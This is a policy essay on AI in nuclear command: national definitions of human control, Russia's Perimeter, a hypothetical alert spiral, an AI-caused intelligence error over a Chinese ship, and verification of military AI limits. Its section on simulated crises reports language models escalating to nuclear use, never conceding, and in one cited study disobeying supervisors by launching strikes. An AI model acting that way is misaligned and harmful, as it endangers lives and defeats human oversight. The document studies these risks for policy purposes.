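American policy sets a lower standard of human involvement for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. For conventional weapons, officials mostly avoid the word "control" and speak of human judgement, because nobody can supervise a missile continuously from launch to impact. Britain also lets the degree of human involvement vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

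France emphasizes responsibility more than supervision. An ethics committee of its armed forces ministry wants clear chains of responsibility for command and execution, whatever functions the AI performs. A heavily automated system could meet that standard if an identifiable officer were responsible for it. An American lawyer reviewing the same system would ask at which points a person had to act.

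Su and colleagues report that Russia argues it is inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or the forms and degrees of human involvement. The head of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because specialists had not yet fully studied the technology. The word "currently" makes this a judgement about the state of the technology rather than a promise to keep humans in the decision. Russia made a much firmer statement in 2026, when it called human judgement "an immutable constant".

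Some non-nuclear governments object to the phrase "human control" for a different reason. Their officials privately told the United States that promising human control over nuclear use might legitimize a human decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, this objection is why the sentence on nuclear weapons was removed from the American political declaration on military AI.

### Perimeter

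Russia's Perimeter system shows how much these differences matter. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985 so that its forces could retaliate even if an attack killed the leadership. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, which suggests a machine that launches by itself, but former Soviet officers describe a less automatic system.

In their account, the military leadership first has to activate the system during a crisis. Sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory, such as shaking ground, flashes and radiation. If the sensors detect these signs and communication with the leadership has failed, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the crew, but the leadership rejected it.

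Karakaev said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. How it works today is secret, and there is no public evidence that it uses machine learning. Saltini found that some Russian experts see a possible role for AI in sending launch orders semi-automatically, but they were not describing Perimeter.

A Russian and an American official could agree on how Russia's Perimeter system works and still disagree about whether it keeps humans in control. The Russian could truthfully say that it leaves the decision to people, because leaders activate it and officers fire the rockets. The American could reply that sensors and switches determine whether an attack has happened and whether the leadership is still alive. Those steps are "critical to informing" the decision, and the American pledge reserves such steps for people.

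### How a mismatch could do harm

Two hypothetical countries, Arvia and Belmora, have both promised that only a person will decide to use nuclear weapons, and both keep the promise.

Arvia lets software raise the alert level of its nuclear forces. Its generals see a raised alert as a precaution that anyone can reverse. When the alert level rises, trucks carry missiles out of their garages and off-duty crews return to base. In Belmora only the president can raise the alert level, so Belmoran analysts treat a raised alert as a sign of what a leader intends.

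One night Belmora holds an unannounced air exercise. Arvia's software combines the unusual flights with a faulty satellite reading, and at 2:00 it orders the trucks out. A Belmoran satellite photographs them at 2:40. Belmora's analysts conclude that Arvia's president is preparing to strike, because in Belmora only the president could give such an order. Belmora's president raises the alert level. Arvia's software treats this as further evidence of an attack and raises Arvia's alert level again.

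Belmora's president now calls to ask why Arvia's president sent out the missiles. The true answer is "I didn't," but in Belmora that sounds like a lie. The leaders are closer to war than they were at midnight, even though the hotline works and both pledges are intact.

### Words, doctrine and interest

Arvia and Belmora might understand AI risk differently because they use the same words for different things, because their forces work differently, or because one of them benefits from the difference. Talking can resolve only the first of these.

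Even the word "AI" causes misunderstandings. When discussing nuclear command, RSIS uses it for systems that learn from large amounts of data and excludes those that follow programmed rules. Saltini includes rule-based systems, and on that basis writes that nuclear powers have used AI in their command systems since the Cold War. Two officials using these different definitions could argue about whether AI should enter nuclear command without at first realizing that one of them thinks it is already there. Saltini found that even policy specialists are generally confused about what AI is.

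Translation can also affect what an agreement covers. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese side of an American-Chinese expert dialogue defines "weapons" as instruments that people use to attack or defend themselves, while "weapons and equipment" also includes related technical equipment that supports combat. If an agreement limited AI in weapons, the choice between these two Chinese terms could determine whether the limit covered a warning radar.

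The United States has recently made its AI vocabulary harder to translate. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* describes a September 2026 executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", a term specialists already used for hypothetical future machines. VOA used the new term in reporting that Trump and Xi want humans involved in military decisions made using "SI". A Chinese official who took the term in its older sense might think the understanding covers only future machines, not existing targeting software. An interpreter could clear this up by asking which meaning is intended.

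Even with perfect translation, states would still differ in doctrine and forces. Arvia may depend on trucks that survive only if they leave their garages quickly, so its generals would want fast software whatever they called it. Saltini expects a state's nuclear policy to shape its use of AI. She expects China, which has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, to favour early warning, rapid response and accurate retaliation, and states that allow first use to favour early warning and rapid decision support. These predictions are so similar that declared policy does not seem to explain much about how states would use AI.

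Geography and missile types probably explain more of these differences. Britain can wait out an attack because at least one of its missile submarines is always at sea, so its greatest need is a reliable radio link to that submarine. China has built many new missile silos, whose positions an enemy knows. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile forces, wrote in 2020 that the country could react within minutes and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. He was not stating official policy, but if he is right, China's need for fast warning has grown. India and Pakistan have less time to react to an attack than any of the P5 because they are neighbours. Talks can help countries understand each other's situations, but changing those situations would require different forces or deployments.

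Differences rooted in interest are the hardest to resolve, because a government that benefits from a difference will not want to end it. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (July 2024) suggests why China had not agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command. The United States had already bound itself by public statements, so China had little to gain from a deal and may have wanted concessions on chip exports first. The article described a formal pact on keeping humans in the loop as highly implausible. The Biden-Xi statement four months later was not a pact and covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The forecast was therefore too pessimistic about agreement on the principle, but it has held up for the other steps in nuclear command.

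Conflicts of interest call for a trade, and the same article proposes splitting the "loop" into separate steps and bargaining over each. For example, the United States might guarantee full human control over nuclear targeting in return for a Chinese guarantee of human control over the final decision. China has since given its assurance on the final decision without that exchange, so American negotiators would now have to ask for something else, such as human control over alert levels.

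Outsiders often can't tell whether states disagree about definitions or interests, because arguing about definitions is a respectable way to hide a conflict of interests. Russia objects to limits on the grounds that states lack shared definitions, yet it also refuses to discuss degrees of human involvement, which states would have to discuss to define human control. This suggests that Russia is protecting its freedom of action, though Russian officials may also fear that Western governments would write definitions to suit Western forces.

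### Glossaries and expert meetings

The longest-running effort to close the gap is a Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Participants found early on that they could not understand each other's positions precisely without shared definitions (Brookings, 2025), so they decided to write a glossary.

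Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) consists of two glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, said in China Daily that the definitions helped participants "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Separate definitions suit that purpose better than a compromise, which would hide the disagreement.

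Work on the glossary is slow. The first version appeared in August 2024, and the participants added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. AI companies released several generations of models in those 17 months. The nine terms came from a February 2025 meeting in Munich, where the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk but defined only nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

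The dialogue has also produced some agreement on substance, though it is modest for nine rounds of talks. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that experts on both sides want the international community to watch closely for AI's security risks, including its unpredictability. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US China AI dialogue*, the American side described the glossary as a contribution to public knowledge and urged the two governments to narrow their differences themselves. The governments agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI.

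Other meetings dealt more directly with nuclear command. In one dialogue, American and Chinese experts identified several ways cyber operations could cause a nuclear crisis. A state might spy on nuclear command networks or attack a system that serves both civilian and military users, and a third party might try to provoke a conflict between the two powers. At the European Leadership Network's workshops, experts from the P5 agreed that fully automating nuclear decisions was unacceptable and that AI could help with warning, communications and decision support. But they could not establish how far their governments' ideas of a human in the loop overlapped.

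Saltini proposes scoring AI models by risk and keeping the riskiest out of nuclear command. She considers large language models especially dangerous there because they are opaque and unreliable. Scoring would let governments compare what a system does and how it fails without first agreeing on a definition of AI. They would still have to agree on the scores, and a state would have to describe secret software to anyone checking its scores.

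Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that the world still lacks a framework for classifying and responding to AI risks, and that states must agree on how to recognize an incident and who is responsible for it. If American officials use the planned incident channel to report only failures that cause damage, while Chinese officials expect to hear about every model that escapes a test, the Chinese side will suspect concealment when no report arrives.

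Expert meetings also do not fully represent national views. The Chinese participants who speak publicly tend to favour cooperation. Just before the May summit, for example, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, called the idea of an AI race deeply problematic. The newsletter aisafetychina, which reported the remark, cautions that such views are not government policy. Russia, India and Pakistan have no part in the American-Chinese glossary.

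### The case for staying vague

Some ambiguity is deliberate and can be useful. Nuclear powers have long been vague about when they would use their weapons. France says it would defend its "vital interests" but does not list them, so that an enemy can't calculate how far it can safely go. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. Uncertainty about AI might deter in the same way. An enemy who does not know whether Perimeter is active, or how quickly it would respond, can't count on killing Russia's leaders to prevent retaliation.

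Perimeter also shows that a secret system can reassure its owner. If Soviet leaders trusted that someone would retaliate after their deaths, they had less need to launch on an uncertain warning. Some of the system's former officers say this was part of its purpose. But the Soviet Union told almost nobody about Perimeter, so it could hardly have deterred the United States.

Vagueness can also make agreement possible. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations with China, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text used a verb that normally means "recognize". Diplomats on both sides knew about the difference, and relations have survived it for more than 40 years. The 2024 American-Chinese statement on nuclear decisions similarly left "control" undefined. If the presidents had insisted on a definition,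 they would have had to discuss warning, targeting and alert levels, and might not have reached any agreement.

Ambiguity can also serve one side at the expense of the other. Lawfare described China's position in 2018 as strategic ambiguity, because Chinese delegates called for a ban on autonomous weapons within days of submitting a paper that defined them very narrowly. China could take credit for supporting a ban while its industry kept developing nearly everything other countries would call an autonomous weapon. Governments that overlooked the narrow definition would have overestimated what China was offering to ban.

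Vagueness does more harm when a rival must interpret a visible act quickly. Governments don't need an exact definition of "vital interests" in ordinary times, but analysts in Arvia and Belmora had less than an hour to decide what moving trucks meant, and the vague pledge misled them. Governments could therefore leave "human control" undefined in a public declaration and still tell each other privately which people or systems are allowed to move a missile launcher.

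## Whether keeping a human in the decision is enough

Even if the nuclear powers agreed on what human control means and all kept a person in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, an accidental nuclear war could still happen, because that person would act on whatever the warning and advice systems reported. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that ruling out autonomous launch does little to address the real risks of an unintended launch. In their view, the danger arises before the decision, when software detects a threat, interprets it or recommends a response.

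Today's AI is unreliable, opaque and vulnerable to hacking, and its recommendations may not match its users' goals. A person who makes the final decision still faces all these problems, and can add to them by trusting a wrong output or hesitating over a correct one when time is short.

### How much protection a person adds

Saltini and Pan want governments to promise a result instead of a procedure, as the regulators of nuclear power stations learned to do. American regulators used to prescribe which safety features a reactor must have. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study estimated how likely various accidents were, and regulators made many more such estimates after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 they had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. For accidental nuclear launch, Saltini and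 Pan suggest a ceiling such as a one-in-ten-million chance per year.

Engineers would check a system against the ceiling with an event tree, which starts from a fault and multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard fails. The numbers below are invented. In the first column, officers check a false warning against raw sensor data, and in the second, against a summary written by the same faulty software.

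| Step | Officers see raw data | Officers see an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports a false threat | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Backup systems miss the error | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Officers miss the error | 1 time in 10 | Nearly always |
| The leader acts on the warning | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Accidental launch | Once in 1,000,000 years | Once in about 100,000 years |

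Neither design meets the ceiling. A government could make the same pledge about either, because both keep people in the decision, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. The officers add protection only if they can see something that the software has not already processed.

The ceiling has a serious weakness as a treaty limit. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, so no record could confirm a rate of one accident in ten million years, and a government could choose its inputs to get the answer it wanted. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods deal poorly with human and organizational failures, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk at all. The method looks more useful for comparing two designs, as in the table, than for proving that either is safe.

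### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed American personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were reportedly in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation.

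Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the story public on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to a later report, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

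The second use may have done as much harm as the first. An officer who might have questioned a chatbot's answer had little reason to question a document in the usual format, and several people could read the document without knowing that its central claim came from a machine.

Almost all of this comes from unnamed sources. Four people described the episode to CNN, and only two of them mentioned the boarding party. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that had supplied the intelligence, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was wrong depends on the same sources.

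The retellings also differ. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* gives Iran as the destination, while The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify one. Most outlets attribute the remarks that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war" to one source, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two people.

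The remark about war is one person's judgement, and a case from 1993 gives some reason to doubt it. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, and inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. Human analysts had made a similar mistake without a chatbot. But that dispute lasted weeks and ended in an agreed inspection, whereas in 2026 armed personnel were about to board based on a report that nobody had properly checked.

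The case supports both people who doubt the value of a human in the loop and people who trust human control. Humans were involved throughout, from the person who put the question to the chatbot and the person who sent out the report to the officers who planned an armed operation based on it. But officials also stopped the operation, and a fully automated system might have gone ahead. They were able to stop it because somebody went back to the underlying intelligence while there was still time to act. Commanders can recall aircraft on their way to a ship, but an American president facing a missile warning would have about seven minutes and could not recall a launch order.

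No nuclear pledge would have prevented the error. Most cover only the final decision. Even the broader American, British and French pledge requires only human "control and involvement", and the analyst was involved.

It is hard to tell from one case how often people catch such mistakes. One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express. But an error that nobody notices is not reported, so the known cases will make human checking look more reliable than it is. Checking also seems to be getting harder. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the spread of AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 calls for giving advanced AI tools to three million civilian and military personnel, and there is no single standard for checking the tools' output. Hindustan Times'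 *US military AI blunder* quotes a source who said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

The Chinese scholar Shen Yi of Fudan University drew much the same lesson, telling the state-run Global Times that AI's advantages create risks when speed comes before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

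### What language models do in simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship case got a fact wrong, but a model with correct facts could still give dangerous advice. Researchers have tested this by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one and notified only the side that had made the choice.

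In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or passed each step.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, only through simulated accidents |

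No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The rules of the game encouraged these results. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game outright, so a model that made concessions while its opponent attacked would lose. The limitations Payne lists include the small number of games, the narrow range of scenarios and how quickly the models become outdated, but not the scoring.

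Payne's more useful finding is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. With one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, an official who had tested the model only without deadlines would have judged it cautious.

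A much larger test seems to contradict Payne. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models made nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues see this as consistent with the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using the weapons, while Payne found that the taboo did not restrain the models.

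Part of the gap comes from the number of choices in each game. Games in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices on average, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. That is roughly half of Payne's figure, and the scoring, the deadlines and the opponent's threats probably account for much of the rest.

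In Jensen and colleagues' test, the models' answers varied greatly with the country they were advising. On average, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of their answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Real states have different doctrines, so this gap is not necessarily a bias.

The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. They gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis question only 43 per cent of the time. For about a quarter of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a confident answer and not know that asking again might reverse it. Consistency would not guarantee caution. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the crisis scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

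Even the language in which a model reasons can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 37 per cent of runs when it reasoned in Japanese and 93 per cent when it reasoned in English. Just telling the model to write out its analysis in English had therefore more than doubled the original English rate in the same scenario.

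GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It almost never chose to use nuclear weapons when answering Jensen and colleagues' questions, used tactical ones in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's experiment, and launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every condition that Touchent tried. The design of the test mattered more than any fixed tendency in the model. A government therefore cannot certify a model as restrained in general and can only test the complete system, with the prompts, documents and time limits that officers would use.

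Earlier experiments had similar results. Rivera and others (2024) ran wargames among invented countries. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all the models tested escalated at first, and most of them occasionally produced violent or nuclear outliers. Lamparth and others (2024) compared models with national-security experts in an American-Chinese crisis scenario without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Such disobedience would matter more if a military let a model act on its own than if the model only gave advice.

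The models in these experiments were playing games or answering questions about imaginary situations, sometimes with instructions to win, and nothing real was at stake. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same choices, so their results cannot show whether models are more warlike than human leaders. They also left out the official who, under every pledge, would read the advice and could reject it. The experiments are good evidence that these models give unstable advice, but a poor guide to how often that advice would lead to war.

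### How soldiers treat a machine's advice

Whether an official would reject bad advice from an AI system depends on how much they trust it. People may accept a computer's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, or distrust it too readily, which is called algorithm aversion. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect language models to deepen automation bias. Because the models write like people, leaders may mistake a statistical prediction for a reasoned judgement, and may feel less responsible for a decision based on it.

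The evidence from military cadets is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians and better at judging how far to rely on AI. Defense One (2026) reported that one hypothesis had been that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty advice.

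*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments with a realistic copy of a program that armed forces use to choose targets. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They showed strong algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on the program, especially when an attack was likely to kill or injure many civilians. Explaining the program's output reduced this aversion, which is an improvement only when the output is right.

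If distrust grows with the number of lives at risk, a president might be very reluctant to launch on a machine's warning. But the same distrust could lead a president to ignore a machine that correctly identified a false alarm. The studies also leave out the people who matter most in a nuclear crisis. Cadets are at the start of their careers, and *What is Human in Judgment?* calls for similar experiments with more senior officers. The paper adds that automation bias is not the only risk, because decisions high up in a military organization can cause harm even when no operator trusts a machine too much.

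Participants in experiments like these two normally know that a machine is advising them, but the officers who prepared to intercept the ship apparently did not. Any distrust of AI they had therefore could not protect them.

Officers may also lose the ability to check the AI's work over time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI takes over technical detail so that, ideally, people can concentrate on larger choices. People who no longer handle the detail will find it harder to notice when a cargo or heat signature doesn't fit.

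### How AI could make a crisis safer

People make mistakes in nuclear command too, and a ban on all AI there would also exclude software that could catch those mistakes. Despite their warnings, Saltini and Pan accept that AI is in principle well suited to analysing sensor data, identifying objects and combining information from many sources. Used well, it could stop false alarms early and give leaders more time.

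Several past alarms seemed convincing from the warning data alone but implausible to anyone with wider knowledge. In 1983 Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected an American attack to start with more. In 1995 Russian radar operators reported a possible missile that was a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the operators. Software that compared every alert with announced launches, the state of the sensors and the expected pattern of an attack could have given reasons to doubt both alarms within seconds.

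Suppose that over a thousand years, a country's warning system would detect one real attack and raise 200 serious false alarms, or one every five years. Each alarm would have about a 1 in 200 chance of being real. If a second system confirmed every real attack and only 1 in 100 false alarms, the leader would hear of one real attack and two false ones. An alarm confirmed by both systems would still be twice as likely to be false as real, but the leader would face 198 fewer false alarms.

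This benefit disappears if the two systems make the same mistakes. If the second system reads the same faulty feed or was trained on the same simulated attacks, it would confirm most of the 200 false alarms. The leader would see two systems agree and feel more certain without having better evidence. A filter can also dismiss a real attack, and generals who fear that more than a false alarm would set it so loosely that it removed very few alarms.

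AI could also give the president more time to deliberate by speeding up the steps before that, but only if the armed forces did not use the minutes saved for something else, such as preparing more strike options or launching earlier. Software that kept orders moving through a damaged network might help more, because it could reassure leaders, as Perimeter may have done, that they could still retaliate after an attack.

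Payne sees the models as useful outside command systems, for exploring how crises develop. Researchers can simulate thousands of crises, which would be impossible with human players. Planners might learn which messages an opponent tends to misread. But the models would first have to behave as people do, and Payne says researchers still need to establish where they do and don't.

Particular AI tools could therefore plausibly be stabilising, but nobody has yet shown publicly that AI has made a nuclear warning system safer. The most promising tools only give people a reason to doubt an alarm. If such a tool wrongly casts doubt on a real attack, a country that can retaliate later loses some time, but a tool that wrongly confirms a false alarm could lead to nuclear war.

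### What a better pledge would specify

A more useful pledge would state which functions it covers, how much time people must have, and what counts as independent confirmation. The table illustrates the first of these for the main steps in nuclear command, and no government has adopted it.

| Function | What AI may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Flag signals and look for faulty sensors | Confirm the signal on a second kind of sensor |
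| Assessment | Compare the alert with known missiles and announced launches | Record a judgement from the raw data before seeing the software's |
| Intelligence reports | Search, translate and summarise | Check key claims at the source and label what AI wrote |
| Alert level | Display relevant information | Give every order to raise it |
| Strike options | Calculate consequences | Write the list, and keep waiting and negotiating on it |
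| Launch | Carry the message | Decide, authenticate and fire |

The row on intelligence reports addresses the case of the Chinese ship, in which a label might have prompted an officer to look at the source before anyone sent aircraft. The requirement that the list of options include waiting and negotiating addresses the result of Payne's games, in which no model ever made a concession.

A minimum decision time for the leader is the hardest term to agree on, because it conflicts with launch on warning. In Blair's schedule, radars confirm an attack between minutes 10 and 15, and the president must decide by minute 17. If officials had to wait for that confirmation before asking for a decision, the president would have between two and seven minutes. A country that promised a full hour would have to give up launch on warning, because enemy missiles would land first. Governments that rely on launch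 on warning will refuse any such minimum. They might accept a weaker rule that any time AI saves in the early stages goes to the leader's deliberation and not to an earlier launch.

Independent confirmation needs a definition too, because two screens can show the same error. The second source should use a different kind of sensor and different software, and the people who read it should not know the first conclusion. By that standard, the chatbot's answer and the polished report about the ship would count as one source. Designers can also add software tools that make an operator stop and think. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses one kind that questions the operator's reasoning and another that presents evidence against the machine's conclusion. These tools take time, so they fit intelligence work better than the last minutes of a missile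 warning.

Saltini and Pan would probably object that all these terms are prescriptions, which become outdated as the technology changes and can create a false sense of security. A government could partly answer that objection by measuring whether the terms work. During exercises, staff could mix false AI reports with real ones and record how many the officers caught and how quickly. The officers would be as good a safeguard as those in the first column of the event tree if they caught nine in ten, but no better than those in the second if they caught almost none. The exercises would have to run on a separate network, because the American false alarm of 1979 began with a training tape in a live computer.

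## Whether limits on military AI can be checked

A government can run exercises to measure how often its own officers catch a false AI report, but a rival would have to trust the results. The same problem affects almost every promise about AI in nuclear command, and Lin objects to international limits for this reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. However, some limits require much less confidence in compliance than others.

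### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms inspectors have mostly measured physical things. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors told the two missiles apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Trained experts on either side could check the reading against an agreed standard.

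Suppose a treaty bans software that raises the alert level of nuclear forces without an order from a person. Two command posts have the same servers, screens and staff. In one, the program recommends a higher alert level and waits for an officer to give the order. In the other, it sends the order itself. The difference may be a single setting, which satellites cannot see. An inspector who found the permitted setting would not know whether it had been changed the next day. Cheating on a limit on missile silos, by contrast, would take months of digging.

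Military software also tends to have several uses. A program that sorts radar tracks may serve air defence, satellite tracking and missile warning, and a rule about nuclear warning would cover only one of these uses.

Even a complete copy of a program that learned from data might not show whether it keeps within a limit. The program's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned values, and Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for turning these into concepts people can understand are still too immature to produce evidence all experts would accept. They know of no way to verify whether an advanced model would make a decision that led to catastrophic escalation.

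### What openness gives away

Few owners of a military AI system would hand over a copy for inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of reluctance explains why rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when limits would save both of them money. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to find out. The watching state needs a good enough chance of catching a violation, or the other will cheat. But what it learns must not help it so much in a war or an arms race that it would rather break the deal and use the information.

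The chance that monitoring catches a violation must be high enough to deter cheating. Raising that chance requires more access, which exposes more of the inspected state's secrets, so the state's safety sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum chance needed to deter cheating is no higher than that maximum. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

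In the model, monitoring never has to be perfect. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow as much access as necessary. The obstacle is that inspectors would also learn militarily useful information beyond whether the state was complying.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. His fear of the inspectors was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

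The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed a sensor at the exit of one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

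A rival who inspected nuclear warning software and learned which readings trigger an alert could design an attack that stayed below the threshold, or deliberately set off a false alarm. Some claims can be checked without giving away as much. For example, a state could show, without revealing the code or the targets, that a person has to enter a code before a launch order goes out.

### Distinguishability and integration

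In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend this argument to technology with both military and civilian uses. They define distinguishability as how easily the two uses can be told apart, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version. They define integration as how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology can learn about much besides the item in the treaty.

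Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 technologies on both variables and compared the scores with the record of arms control. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements, some without inspections | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

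They call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. This is a forecast, because their data leave out technologies that only improve or support other weapons, which is what much military AI does. The forecast also treats AI as one technology, although the systems in question differ a good deal.

By their definitions, launch software belongs in the top left-hand cell with long-range missiles because it has no civilian counterpart and does only one job. That placement seems too optimistic, because a treaty would ban only launch software that acts without a person, and the permitted version is also military. Nuclear material is a better comparison, since a forbidden activity closely resembles a permitted one but takes place at a small number of sites. Even so, a state would be far more willing to admit foreigners to a power station than to a nuclear command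 post.

Limits on AI decision support would be very hard to check. The same model could draft both budgets and strike options, and examining it could reveal how the whole military plans its operations.

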